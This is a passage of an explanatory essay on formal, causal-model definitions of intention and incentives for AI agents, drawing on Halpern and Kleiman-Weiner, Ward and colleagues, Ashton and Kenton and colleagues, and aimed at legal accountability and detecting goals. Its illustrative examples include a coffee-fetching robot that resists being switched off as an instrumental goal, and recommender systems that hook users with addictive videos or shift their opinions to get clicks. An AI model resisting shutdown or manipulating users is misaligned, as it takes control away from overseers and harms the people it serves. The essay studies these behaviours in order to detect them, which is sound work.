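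Daniel chose Program 1 *rather than Program 2* because of the schools, but he chose it *rather than doing nothing* because of both the schools and the clinics. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the schools-only answer problematic, though it is sensible when the alternative is Program 2.

Another of their examples suggests that they would partly agree. A man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, and turns down one that pays the same and would have pleased his parents. Compared with not working, he took the job for the money and to impress his girlfriend, but compared with the other job, he took it only to impress her, since he would have had the money either way. They accept both answers, and use the other job as the comparison if everybody expected him to take it.

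Leaving out an option can also hide a motive. Suppose someone can save George, or save both Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes. He values each life at 10 and the shoes at 10.5, and subtracts 1 for the time and trouble of any rescue. Saving George is worth 9 and saving the other two is worth 8.5, so he saves George. If we compare this choice only with doing nothing, we see only that he acted to save George. If we include the option of saving Tom and Jim, we see that he was also protecting his shoes.

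Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recommend including the default action, which is often to do nothing, in the set of alternatives, and sometimes also what society regards as the moral choice. If the agent took the default action, the set needs another alternative, because an action can't be compared with itself. They admit that people may disagree about the right set, and so about what the agent intended. This isn't a serious problem if anyone who uses the definition to claim that an agent intended something also states which alternatives they used.

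The range of options also matters to their separate definition of performing an action intentionally rather than by accident. The agent must have had at least one other option, and must have expected no other option to be better. A person with epilepsy doesn't intend to have a seizure, because they have no alternative. Whether someone acting at gunpoint intends the action depends on whether we count refusing and being shot as an option.

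### Two equally good ways to water a plant

The reference set causes more trouble when the agent has two equally good ways to get what it wants. Suppose Alice values the growth of her plants at 10 and can water them with a watering can or a hose. The effort subtracts 1 either way, so each option is worth 9, while doing nothing is worth 0. She uses the can.

If the reference set contains only doing nothing, the definition correctly implies that Alice used the can to make her plants grow. Guaranteeing that they grow makes doing nothing worth 10, which is at least as good as the 9 she gets from using the can. If we add the hose to the reference set, the definition wrongly implies that she watered her plants for no purpose. The hose is already as good as the can before we guarantee anything, so the empty set meets the first condition. Since the empty set is a subset of every other set, no other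 set is minimal.

If the hose is slightly heavier than the can, the tie disappears and, under the definition, she is again trying to make the plants grow. It is hard to believe that such a small difference in weight changes her purpose.

Leaving the hose out of the reference set solves the problem, but to leave out every other route to the same goal, we must already know the goal, which is what we were trying to find out. Using only a neutral default avoids this circularity but misses motives like the one about the shoes.

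The shorter conference version of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's paper avoids the problem, whether or not they intended it to. It requires the alternative to become strictly better than the actual choice, not just as good. The hose is no better than the can, so the empty set fails this requirement. Once growth is guaranteed, doing nothing is better than using either, so the definition correctly implies that Alice wanted the plants to grow.

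But the strict version gets other cases wrong. If the garage had been certain to burn anyway, staying in bed would have been worth exactly as much to Bob as lighting the fire was. Because it would not have been worth more, the strict version implies that he didn't intend to burn the garage, even though that was how he got the money. Adding a small penalty for the effort of lighting the fire would fix this, much as the 2015 model slightly penalizes throwing a switch.

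A third possibility is to compare the action with one alternative at a time, and to count an outcome as intended if it passes the test in any of the comparisons. Compared with doing nothing, Alice used the can to make the plants grow, so the tie with the hose no longer matters. But this also produces implausible intentions. If one of her options was to jump off the roof, then compared with that option she watered her plants partly to stay alive.

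Ward and colleagues' definition keeps the reference set, the "at least as good" comparison and the minimality condition, so anyone who uses it also has to decide how to handle ties.

### From variables to outcomes

So far the definition identifies which variables the agent intended to affect, such as whether a patient lives, but not the values the agent wanted them to take. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a doctor who removes part of a patient's lung because nothing else could cure the cancer. The operation is dangerous and the patient dies. The doctor intended to affect whether the patient lived, but didn't intend the death.

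They therefore add a second step. An agent *intends to bring about* a particular value of a variable if:

- the agent intends to affect that variable,
- the agent thinks the action could produce that value, and
- no other value that the action could produce would be better for the agent.

The doctor thought the operation might kill or cure, and a cure was better, so the doctor intended a cure. An outcome doesn't have to happen to be intended. As Ashton points out, this suits a legal system that punishes failed attempts.

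The third condition is too strict when several results would be good enough. Someone who buys a lottery ticket with a top prize of $5,000,000 might be delighted to win $10,000, but the definition counts only the top prize as intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that "intends" is an odd word here, since we would normally say the buyer *hopes* to win. They suggest that an account of hoping might include all the reasonably good outcomes. Ashton makes a similar complaint about requiring the best outcome. So do Ward and colleagues, who found another flaw in the condition and replaced it.

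### A job that comes with good grades

The minimality condition sometimes excludes too much. In the longer version of their paper, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss an example from the philosopher Sander Beckers, in which a student studies for an exam. Studying will get her good grades, which will get her a job. She values the grades at 10, the job at 10, and studying itself at −1, so studying is worth 19 in total. Either the grades or the job alone would have been reason enough to study, and we would say that she was studying for both.

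Under the definition, however, the student does not intend to get a job. Guaranteeing the job makes not studying worth 10, which isn't enough. Guaranteeing the grades makes it worth 20, which is enough, because the job follows from the grades. The grades therefore form a minimal set by themselves, and any set that contains both the grades and the job is not minimal.

The problem arises because she values the grades for their own sake as well as for the job. If she valued them only for the job, studying would be worth 9, and guaranteeing either the grades or the job would make not studying worth 10. The definition would then correctly count both the grades and the job as intended.

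Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner repair the example by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that the student gets from good grades. She now values the accomplishment, not the grades, for its own sake, and the accomplishment doesn't lead to a job. Not studying is worth 10 if only the accomplishment or only the job is guaranteed, and 20 if both are. The pair is therefore minimal, and the job counts as intended. The grades still count too, because guaranteeing them would bring about the accomplishment and the job.

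This gives the right answer, but all we have changed is how much detail we use to describe the student, and we knew to add detail because the first answer was obviously wrong. With an unfamiliar agent, we might not notice the error. The choice of variables also affects the verdict in the loop version of the trolley problem, where the man's body stops the trolley. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model, as they think causation and blame do. A practical safeguard is to use two variables from the start for any outcome that an agent might value both for itself and for its results.

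### What the definition needs to know

Applying the definition to a complicated agent could take a lot of computation, because with 20 outcomes over a million sets might be the minimal one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that the general problem belongs to a class that most computer scientists believe is harder than the NP-complete problems. They expect real cases to be easier because few outcomes usually matter to an agent at once. If at most three of the 20 matter together, there are only 1,350 non-empty sets to check.

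The definition also needs a utility for situations that could never happen. Ashton applies it to the man who blows up his own plane for the insurance, which requires saying how much the man would value a payout on a plane that never exploded. Ashton asks whether the man should get the benefit of the money in that impossible situation, and whether a utility function that covers it improperly includes information about what causes what.

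The question is easy to answer for the plane, because an insurer could pay by mistake and the man would be glad of the money. It is harder when the outcome and the action are connected by more than cause and effect. For example, nobody can say what a chess player would gain from delivering checkmate in a position where the king can escape, because checkmate means that the king can't escape.

Even for possible situations, the utilities may not exist in any usable form. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that real agents don't have a complete set of probabilities and utilities ready, and that constructing one takes considerable work.

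## Defining which outcomes were intended, and in which circumstances

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition uses one step to identify the variables an agent meant to affect and another to identify the values it wanted them to take. Ward and colleagues replace both steps with one. Their definition applies directly to outcomes, such as a patient's survival, and specifies the circumstances in which the agent intended them. They develop it in three versions, each fixing a problem with the previous one.

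### One outcome, then several

The first version applies the guarantee version of the test to a single outcome. Ward and colleagues try it on the example of a robotic surgeon. A patient with a brain tumour is certain to die without an operation and likely to die even with one. The robot operates, and the patient dies.

Suppose the operation works one time in ten, the robot values the patient's survival at 100, and operating lowers its payoff by 1. Operating is then worth 9 and not operating is worth 0, because the patient would die. Guaranteeing the patient's death if the robot doesn't operate leaves that option at 0. The robot would still operate, so it wasn't operating in order to kill the patient. If leaving the patient alone worked whenever the operation would have, not operating would be worth 10 and the robot would choose that instead, so it was operating in order to save the patient.

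Testing one outcome at a time fails when no single reason is decisive, as with Louis and his bomb. Alice gives money to charity because she wants to help people, have her friends think well of her, and get the tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 2 to her and the donation costs 3, so donating is worth 3 overall and keeping the money is worth 0. If she were sure to get one of the benefits whether or not she donated, keeping the money would be worth 2, and she would still donate. She would keep the money if she were sure to get any two, since keeping it would then be worth 4.

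The second version therefore counts an outcome as intended if it belongs to a minimal set, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition does for variables. Every pair of the three benefits is a minimal set, so Alice intends all three. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter, which she doesn't care about. Adding the newsletter to a set never makes keeping the money more attractive, so the newsletter belongs to no minimal set and is a side effect.

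The size of the minimal sets depends on how far the value of the benefits exceeds the cost of donating. If the donation cost 5, donating would have a net value of 1, and Alice would stop if she were sure of getting any one benefit anyway. If it cost 1, the net value would be 5, and she would stop only if she were sure of all three. She intends each benefit at every price. But at a price of 3, the set of all three benefits is not minimal, so strictly speaking she intends each benefit and each pair but not the three together. It is therefore safer to ask about outcomes one at a time.

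### Outcomes in particular circumstances

A spy in an enemy navy knows whether a minefield lies to the east or the west, and sends signals that direct submarines into it. She intends the submarines to go east when the mines are in the east and west when the mines are in the west. Saying only that she intends them to go east would be wrong, because east is sometimes the safe direction.

Ward and colleagues call each possible combination of all the chance factors a *setting*. Here, a setting specifies where the mines are and everything else the spy doesn't control, such as whether her signal arrives. Suppose her signal gets lost and the submarine picks a direction at random. If it sails into the minefield, the spy gets what she wanted, but she didn't bring it about, because the submarine would have gone there whatever she had signalled.

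The third version excludes this kind of luck by extending the minimality condition to settings. We guarantee an outcome only in the settings where the guarantee is needed to make the alternative as good. We do this with a *contextual intervention*, which fixes a variable in some settings and keeps its usual equation in the others.

In the formal definition, π is the agent's policy, REF(π) is the reference set of other policies, and *U*(π) is the expected utility of following π. Let *Y* be a set of variables. For each variable in *Y* we choose some settings, and *W* stands for all of these choices. *U*(π̂, *Y*, *W*) is the expected utility of following another policy π̂ when each variable in *Y*, in its chosen settings, nevertheless takes the value that π would have given it. By following π, the agent intentionally causes the outcomes of the variables in *O* in setting *e* if:

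- some set *Y* contains *O*, and *e* is one of the chosen settings for every variable in *O*,
- for some π̂ in REF(π), *U*(π) ≤ *U*(π̂, *Y*, *W*), and
- the inequality no longer holds if we remove any variables from *Y* or any settings from *W*.

This is a definition of subjective intention, because the equations, probabilities and utilities describe the world as the agent sees it. Ward and colleagues show why that matters with a story that philosophers have discussed since the 1960s. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's own model, the pedestrian and the uncle are two people. The pedestrian's death gains him nothing, and running over the pedestrian has no effect on his uncle. So he didn't run the man over in order to kill either of them. If the model instead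 described the world as it is, with only one man, Louis would appear to have killed his uncle intentionally.

### The recommender and the sleeping user

Ward and colleagues' main example is a program that recommends videos. It scores 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. Half of the users want comedy and half want drama, and the program has access to each user's preference. It can show a comedy, a drama, or an addictive video that everyone watches. The policy of showing each user what they want gets a perfect score, and so does the policy of showing everyone the addictive video. Suppose the program follows the second policy.

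A policy of always showing comedy scores 0.5 on average because the drama fans leave. If the drama fans were guaranteed to watch, that policy would score 1, which is as good as showing the addictive video. So the program shows the addictive video to make drama fans watch. Guaranteeing that the comedy fans watch would add nothing, since they like comedy. If the alternative is always showing drama, the comedy fans' watching counts as intended instead, so the two comparisons together cover both kinds of user.

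We can add a third kind of user, as common as the other two, who falls asleep with the app running. The app plays all night, so we assume this user is worth 3.

| User | Addictive video | Always comedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wants comedy | 1 | 1 |
| Wants drama | 1 | 0 |
| Falls asleep | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 1.67 | 1.33 |

The second average rises to 1.67 if drama fans are guaranteed to watch, but stays at 1.33 if the app is guaranteed to play to the sleeping user, because it does that under either policy. The program therefore intends the drama fans to watch but doesn't intend anyone to sleep through a night of videos, even though it scores well when someone does.

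The first step of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition correctly implies that the program meant to affect viewing. The second step then treats the best result that could occur as the intended one, which here is the app playing all night to someone asleep. The definition therefore wrongly implies that the program intends viewing during sleep, the only kind it can't influence, and doesn't intend waking viewing, which is what it chose its policy for.

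The older definition can also give the right answer if falling asleep is made a separate variable. That variable would fail the first step because the program can't affect it, and the best remaining result would be that the user watches. But somebody has to notice the problem and redraw the model. The newer definition gives the right answer with either set of variables.

### One alternative or all of them?

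The calculations above left out the most obvious alternative, giving users what they want. That policy already scores as well as the addictive one before we guarantee anything, so the empty set is enough, and we have the same problem as with Alice's hose. By the definition, the program would then have had no purpose in showing everyone addictive videos.

Whether this happens depends on how we read the minimality condition. In Ashton's restatement of the older definition, the agent's choice has to compete with the best policy or action in the whole reference set. Ward and colleagues require that the inequality hold for *some* alternative and that nothing smaller satisfy the same inequality. Since the inequality mentions a particular alternative, the natural reading is that we pick one and keep it fixed, as their proofs do. On that reading, the helpful policy causes no problem, because the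 comparison with always showing comedy still reveals what the program intended.

The drawback is the same one we saw when we compared Alice watering her plants with jumping off the roof. If one of the program's options is to crash the app, then compared with that option, it recommends videos partly to keep the app running. I think this drawback is worth accepting, because machine-learning systems often have several equally good policies, while a silly alternative is easy to notice as long as whoever reports the intention also reports the comparison.

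When the helpful policy is the only alternative considered, the program still has no purpose, which is the correct result. It had a reason to make people watch, but nothing in the model gave it a reason to use addictive videos rather than good ones.

Fixing the alternative doesn't change the result for the student whose good grades lead to a job, because she has only one alternative. Guaranteeing the grades still makes not studying worth 20, against 19 for studying, so the job doesn't count as intended.

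Strangely, this could change if the model included the roll of a ten-sided die that has nothing to do with the exam. We could then guarantee the grades on nine of the ten possible rolls, which would make not studying worth 18, and guarantee only the job on the tenth, which would add 1. The total of 19 is just enough, and removing any guarantee would leave too little. Read literally, the definition would then imply that the student intends to get the job.

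That is the right answer for a bad reason, and the same trick gives the wrong answer in a case that the older definition got right. When Louis planted his bomb at a cost of 10, valuing Rufus's death at 95 and Sibella's at 5, the older definition didn't count her death as intended. With the die, we can guarantee each death on nine rolls out of ten. Staying at home is then worth exactly 90, the same as planting the bomb, so Sibella's death counts as intended.

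An irrelevant die shouldn't affect what anyone intends. The simplest repair is to first require that no smaller set of variables would be enough in *any* choice of settings, and only then trim the settings. This restores the sensible verdict on Louis. It also brings back the problem with the student, which can still be fixed as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner proposed, by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment.

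### An agent must believe it can make a difference

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, then its decision is an actual cause of the outcome in the agent's own model. "Actual cause" is Halpern's term, and it means roughly that the outcome would not have happened without the decision, perhaps with some other facts held as they were.

The proof relies on the minimality condition. This condition excludes any setting where the outcome would also have happened under the alternative policy, because guaranteeing the outcome there would achieve nothing. A gambler who wins at roulette therefore didn't intentionally cause the ball to land on red, unless he believes he can steer it.

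They also conclude that an agent can't intentionally cause an outcome that would be the same whatever it did. This is right about the sleeping user, but it is slightly too general. Suppose Alice can hang two equally heavy flowerpots from opposite ends of a beam, or leave both on the ground. She wants the left pot up and the beam level, and neither is worth anything to her without the other. The beam will be level either way. But if we guarantee only that the left pot is up, leaving the right one on the ground makes the beam tip. We have to guarantee the level beam as well, so it belongs to a minimal set and counts as intended.

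That seems correct, because the right-hand pot is there only to keep the beam level. The stronger conclusion fails, but the theorem still holds, because Halpern's notion of a cause lets us hold the left pot in place while we ask what difference her decision made.

### Coffee, shutdown and the shape of the diagram

Most of what an agent intends is a means to something else. Ward and colleagues imagine a robot that fetches coffee. To do this, it has to get beans, work the espresso machine, and stop anyone from switching it off before it has finished. Suppose the coffee is worth 10 to the robot and each task subtracts 1, so doing all three leaves 7. If nobody were going to switch the robot off, it could skip the third task and end up with 8. So it resists being switched off in order to stay on, an instrumental goal that nobody gave it. This goal is worrying for people who want to be able to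 turn their robots off.

We can often tell which outcomes could be instrumental goals without knowing any numbers, using a diagram of the causal model with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision through the outcome to its utility. If no path leads from the decision to the outcome, the outcome is the same under every policy, so guaranteeing it changes nothing. If no path leads from the outcome to the utility, guaranteeing the outcome can't make an alternative any better. For example, an arrow runs from Bob's fire to Alice's car, but none runs from the car to anything Bob cares about, so he can't have lit the fire to destroy the car.

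They also prove a converse. For any diagram with such a path, some choice of equations and probabilities makes the agent intend the outcome. In one construction, each variable on the path copies the one before it, so a high setting of the decision produces high values along the path and the maximum utility at the end. Guaranteeing a high value anywhere on the path then gives the maximum utility under any policy. But the converse guarantees only that *some* equations would do this, so a diagram alone can rule out an intention but cannot establish one.

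*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) had already applied the same rule about paths to incentives. By its definition, an agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if, under every optimal policy, the agent's expected utility can change when that variable responds as if the agent had made a different decision, while everything else responds to the decision it did make.

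Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that chooses posts to get clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, and the opinions influence what the user clicks on, so the opinions lie on a path from the decision to the reward. The system may get more clicks by choosing posts that stir up strong emotions, because emotional users could be easier to predict. They suggest rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead, using a separate model of the user's original opinions. Changing the user's opinions then has no effect on the reward, which removes the path. The model has to predict what the user would have clicked on with their *original* opinions, or changes in opinion will affect the reward again.

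Incentives and intentions share this rule, but they can differ for a particular agent. The video recommender without its sleeping users is an example, once we add a variable for whether the user is hooked. The addictive video hooks people, and a hooked user will watch anything. If the drama fans were guaranteed to be hooked, always showing comedy would work as well as showing the addictive video. By that comparison, the program hooks drama fans to keep them watching. But it has no instrumental control incentive to hook anyone, because the helpful policy is also optimal and doesn't rely on users being hooked. An analysis of incentives would show that an optimal program doesn't have to hook people, but would miss that this one does.

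### Ashton's requirements

In 2021, Ashton listed twelve requirements for a definition of intent that a court could apply to an algorithm. Ward and colleagues compare their definition with a later list of seven, and believe it satisfies all but the one about side effects.

| Requirement | Does the subjective definition satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| The agent must foresee that its action could cause the result | Yes, because the decision must be a cause in the agent's own model |
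| The result need not be likely | Yes, any chance above zero will do |
| Foreseeability and causation depend on the agent's own view | Yes, the model describes the agent's beliefs |
| Intent does not depend on success | Yes, with a small addition |
| Whoever intends an end also intends the necessary means | Usually |
| Near-certain side effects can count as oblique intent | No |
| Intending a result of future actions requires a commitment to those actions | Yes, if the policy is fixed |

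The requirement about success needs an addition because the definition attributes an outcome to an agent only in settings where the outcome happens. It therefore can't attribute survival to the robot in the setting where the patient dies. Ward and colleagues answer that intent depends on the agent's model and not on reality, but the robot's model includes the possibility that the operation fails. We can solve this by saying that the robot acted with the intention of saving the patient if it intentionally causes survival in at least one setting that it considers possible.

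The requirement about means fails if the agent enjoys what it is doing. Suppose Bob gets a thrill worth 1 from striking the match. Lighting the fire is then worth 7 to him, while staying in bed would be worth only 6 even if lightning were certain to burn the garage down. So burning the garage doesn't count as intended, even though the payout does and Bob has no other way to get it. Treating the thrill as a separate outcome fixes this, because guaranteeing both the burning and the thrill makes staying in bed worth 7. As with the student, getting the right answer depends on listing enough variables.

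Treating the whole policy as a single choice commits the agent, because that choice settles in advance what it will do later. This suits a program that has finished training. Ashton similarly notes that an algorithm deployed with a fixed policy is arguably committed to what it will do. This approach suits people and programs that keep learning less well, because they can adopt a policy and later abandon it. Ward and colleagues leave models with several separate decisions to future work.

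Lawyers partly decide how closely such a definition has to match a state of mind. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that the law uses intent to allocate blame and manage risk, routinely infers or imputes it, and has never treated it as a simple report of what was in someone's head. If this is right, a court could adopt a definition like this one without first deciding whether software has a mind.

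### Adding oblique intent

A court would still want to know about side effects that the agent knew were coming. Ashton supplies a definition of oblique intent that builds on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's. It would work just as well with the newer definition, because all it needs is that the agent directly intends something. We choose a level of confidence *C* between 0 and 1. The agent obliquely intends a side effect of its action if, by its own estimate, either of these is true:

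- the probability of the side effect, given the action, is greater than *C*
- the probability of the side effect, given the action *and* the intended outcome, is greater than *C*

In the example of the plane owner with the bomb, Ashton values the insurance money at 100 and the owner's alternative, a shopping trip, at 1. If the deaths are valued at, say, −20, planting the bomb is worth 80. If the passengers were going to die anyway, planting the bomb would still be worth 80 and going shopping would be worth −19. The owner would still plant the bomb, so he doesn't directly intend the deaths. But if the bomb is certain to go off, the deaths are also certain, so they meet the first condition.

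The second condition covers unreliable bombs. If the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, the passengers will probably survive, so the first condition doesn't count their deaths as obliquely intended. But if the owner gets what they want, a destroyed plane and a cheque, everyone on board dies. The second condition therefore counts the deaths as obliquely intended at any level of *C*. The verdict is the same if the bomb turns out to be a dud, or even a fake sold by the police, because the test uses the owner's own estimate of the odds.

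Neither condition involves the agent's utilities, so a court wouldn't have to work out how much the owner minded about the passengers. But it would have to choose a value for *C*, and English law gives no number for it, only "virtual certainty". The conditions also count trivial side effects as obliquely intended. Ashton admits that it is slightly strange to say the owner obliquely intends not to go shopping.

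Harms that come with a rescue are harder to classify. The robotic surgeon doesn't obliquely intend the patient's death, however likely, because Ashton excludes any variable that the agent directly meant to affect. But a father who throws his child from a burning building to save the child's life, knowing that the fall will cause serious injuries, does obliquely intend the injuries, because injury and death are different variables. J. C. Smith, a legal scholar whom Ashton cites, wanted the definition of oblique intent itself to protect people like the father. Under Ashton's extension, that protection has to come from other parts of the law, such as the defence of necessity.

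In a discussion of recklessness, Ashton points out that a tiny risk can become a near-certainty when an automated system takes it often enough. Human defendants rarely face this problem. Suppose a self-driving taxi service makes a million trips, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance of injuring someone. The chance of at least one injury is over 99.99%. The software obliquely intends to hurt someone if we apply the extension to the policy as a whole, but not if we apply it to a single trip. Applying it to whole policies would also mean that every large bus company obliquely intends to hurt people. It is more sensible to judge one trip at a time and ask separately whether the total risk was reasonable.

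## Replacing the agent's beliefs and utilities with its observed behaviour

To apply the subjective definition to Alice, we had to know what she believes about her plants and how much she values their growth. We can't simply look these up for a trained program. Ward and colleagues therefore define behavioural intention, which depends only on whether the agent's policy changes when we fix certain outcomes. They prove that the two definitions agree for agents that satisfy two assumptions.

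### A record of what the agent would do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. Ward and colleagues turn this idea into a *policy oracle*, a rule that maps each possible intervention to the policy the agent would follow if it knew about the intervention. Part of Alice's might look like this:

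| Intervention | Alice's policy |
|---|---|
| None | Water the plants |
| The plants will grow whatever she does | Leave them alone |
| The floor will be wet whatever she does | Water the plants |

An observer could fill in this table, and see which outcome changes her policy, without knowing what Alice values.

In the formal definition, *M* is the causal model, Γ is the oracle, and π = Γ(*M*) is the policy the agent actually follows. *M*(*Y*, *W*) is the same model after we fix each variable in *Y*, in its chosen settings, at the value π would have given it. The agent behaviourally intends the outcomes of the variables in *O* in setting *e* if:

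- some set *Y* contains *O*, and *e* is one of the chosen settings for every variable in *O*,
- Γ(*M*(*Y*, *W*)) ≠ Γ(*M*), and
- the policy no longer changes if we remove any variables from *Y* or any settings from *W*.

Only the second condition is substantially new. It compares two policies instead of the two utilities compared in the subjective definition, so the behavioural definition's model needs no utilities. The model also describes the world as it is, rather than as the agent sees it.

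If an observer finds that Alice stops donating to charity only when she is sure of getting at least two of the donation's three benefits anyway, the observer can conclude that she intends all three. The observer doesn't need to know how much she values each one. But this method replaces each calculation with an experiment, and Ward and colleagues admit that checking every minimal set is infeasible in practice.

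### Why the two definitions agree

Ward and colleagues' theorem makes two assumptions about the agent:

1. **Robust optimality:** under every intervention, the agent's policy maximises its expected utility.
2. **Ties:** the agent follows a policy instead of an alternative only if the policy is worth strictly more.

Given both, an agent behaviourally intends an outcome if and only if it subjectively intends it.

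The proof relies on the fact that π is worth the same if we fix outcomes at the values π would give them anyway, so only the alternatives can become more attractive. For example, watering is worth 9 to Alice whether or not her plants are sure to grow, because they grow when she waters them.

Suppose fixing some outcomes makes the agent switch from π to another policy, π̂. By the first assumption, π̂ is optimal in the changed world, so it is worth at least as much there as π. Since π is worth the same in both worlds, π̂ is worth at least as much in the changed world as π was in the original, which is the inequality the subjective definition requires.

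Suppose instead that the inequality holds. If π̂ has become worth more than π, an optimal agent has to abandon π. If the two are worth the same, an optimal agent could stick with π, and it switches only because of the second assumption.

The published proof doesn't cover minimal sets, but the second assumption also applies to them. If a smaller set of outcomes were enough to make some alternative as good as π, the agent would already have switched when we fixed that set.

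An agent can switch to any of its options, so the behavioural definition compares its policy with a reference set containing all of them. The theorem therefore doesn't hold if we read the subjective definition as comparing the policy with a single fixed alternative, the reading which implied that Alice waters her plants partly to stay alive. Behaviourally, she has no such intention. Guaranteeing growth is enough to stop her watering, so her survival belongs to no minimal set, even if jumping off the roof is one of her options. Her hose isn't a counterexample either, because fixing nothing doesn't change her policy and so the empty set never meets the second condition.

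### Habits, upsets and ties

Suppose Alice has watered her plants every morning for ten years, and carries on after a neighbour takes over the job. Watering is worth 9 to her and leaving the plants alone is now worth 10, so her policy is no longer optimal. The subjective definition still implies that she took up watering to make the plants grow, but the behavioural definition wrongly implies that she didn't, because her policy hasn't changed. The behavioural definition would make the same error about rats that press a lever out of habit.

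A suboptimal agent can also change its policy for no good reason. If Alice learns that the floor will be wet whatever she does, she may be so annoyed that she forgets to water the plants. The behavioural definition would then imply that she had been watering them to make a puddle. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may ascribe intentions to a very broad range of systems, since it only requires the policy to change. They consider it more appropriate for systems that can be better modelled as rational agents.

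Ties cause errors even when the agent is optimal. If Bob's garage were certain to burn down anyway, lighting the fire and staying in bed would both be worth 6 to him. If he then stays in bed, the behavioural definition correctly implies that he meant to burn the garage. If he lights the fire anyway, it wrongly implies that he didn't, though the choice loses him nothing.

The problem is worse for the video recommender, because showing an addictive video doesn't lower its score. Once every user is certain to watch, all of its policies get a perfect score. It may well carry on as before, and an observer would then conclude that it had never been trying to make anyone watch.

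The opposite error can occur when an agent is indifferent between two routes. Alice's can and hose are equally good, and she might happen to pick up the hose on the day we tell her the floor will be wet. Her policy has changed, so the test wrongly counts the puddle as intended.

Taken literally, the second assumption can't hold for Alice, since neither the can nor the hose is worth strictly more than the other. The proof in the appendix suggests a weaker version, in which the agent has a baseline policy and departs from it only to gain something. This gives the right result for Bob if staying in bed is his baseline, but it doesn't determine whether Alice will use the can or the hose.

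Kenton and colleagues rule out what they call unmotivated switches by assuming instead that an agent has a fixed order of preference among policies and always takes the first of those that tie for best. If Alice's order is doing nothing, then the can, then the hose, she never switches without a reason, and she stops as soon as stopping is just as good. Real systems may have no such order. If a system varies its behaviour at random, an observer would need to repeat each experiment and check whether the frequency of a choice changes.

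### A mouse, some ice and a piece of cheese

Kenton and colleagues want to discover which parts of a system are agents and what those agents care about. Their simplest example is a mouse that can go left or right on an icy floor. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. The mouse slips 25% of the time and ends up on the side it didn't choose. It therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time if it chooses right and 30% if it chooses left.

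If someone starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to notice, it will start going left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe won't grow if someone widens the pipe. Although the rock stopped the water, it wasn't there for that reason.

The same method can separate what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. Suppose the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose. It will learn to aim left to end up on the right. Now suppose its chance of getting cheese is the same wherever it ends up. If it no longer adjusts to the ice, it cared about its position only because of the cheese. This removal test breaks the link between the mouse's position and the cheese, instead of the link between its choice and its position.

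Kenton and colleagues prove that an algorithm can identify every decision and goal in a system, given enough experiments of this kind. The proof assumes that the agents are optimal, that they break ties in a fixed order, and that the experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any way. Few experimenters have that much control outside a computer simulation.

### Dividing up the world in the same way

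The algorithm's answer also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If we leave out the cheese and record only which way the mouse chose and where it ended up, the mouse will appear to want to be on the right for its own sake.

Ward and colleagues' definition has the same weakness. They state that inferring intentions from behaviour requires the observer and the agent to share a model of the environment. In the earlier example, Louis ran over a pedestrian without realising that the man was the uncle he was on his way to kill. An observer who knows who the pedestrian is has one variable for the man's death, while Louis has one for his uncle's death and another for the pedestrian's. So the observer has one intervention to make, but two ways to describe it to Louis. He turns the car round if the observer tells him that his uncle is certain to die today, but keeps driving if told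 that some pedestrian is certain to die today.

Modelling a system at the wrong level of detail can hide its goal completely. Many systems learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program discovers by trial and error how to get more of a numerical reward. Some have a critic, which estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an actor, which takes the action that the critic rates highest. If we treat only the critic as an agent, the system does not seem to aim at influencing the reward, because the critic's goal is to make accurate estimates. But the two parts together clearly pursue reward. Kenton and colleagues show that a coarser model, with only the action, its result and the reward, correctly represents the system as pursuing reward.

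They also find a gap in the proposal by Everitt and colleagues to reward a recommender for predicted clicks rather than real ones. If developers fit the predictions to past clicks, a change in how people react to posts will change the predictions and therefore what the system learns to recommend. The system then adapts to its influence on people, even though the original diagram has no path through their opinions.

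### Frozen policies and the processes that made them

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will keep switching it on as the room gets colder. But if the designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone isn't an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is.

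They apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. Developers usually freeze the policy when training ends. If the effects of its actions later change, the policy stays the same, although retraining would produce a different one. So they count the training process as an agent, but generally not the trained policy.

The result of the test can depend on whether the program is retrained after its circumstances change. Suppose developers train a robot to water a greenhouse, with a small penalty for using electricity, and then install sprinklers. If they leave the policy frozen, the robot will go on watering wet plants, so by the behavioural definition it does not intend to make them grow. If they retrain it with the sprinklers on, it will learn to stay on its charger, which implies that the system of robot and training does water the plants to make them grow.

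Retraining shows what the training process favours, but the robot we are studying may have learnt something else. Its developers might have wanted healthy plants and ended up with a robot that follows a fixed route with the tap open. Retraining would probably produce a robot that behaves differently, but that difference would be little evidence of the first robot's aims.

A frozen policy can still pass the test if it receives information about the change. Suppose the robot has a sensor that detects sprinklers, and its training included days with and without them. A single frozen policy could then water on days without sprinklers and stay on the charger on days with them. If we treat the sensor reading as information about the intervention, and what the robot does next as its policy, the robot adapts without retraining. Ward and colleagues treat language models this way, since a user can describe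 a change in the prompt.

Adaptation also takes different amounts of time. MacDermott and colleagues borrow a scale from Dennett, on which agents may adapt by evolution, experience, planning, or learning from others. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may evolve warmer fur over many generations. Anyone who reports whether a system adapted should therefore say how long they waited and whether they retrained it.

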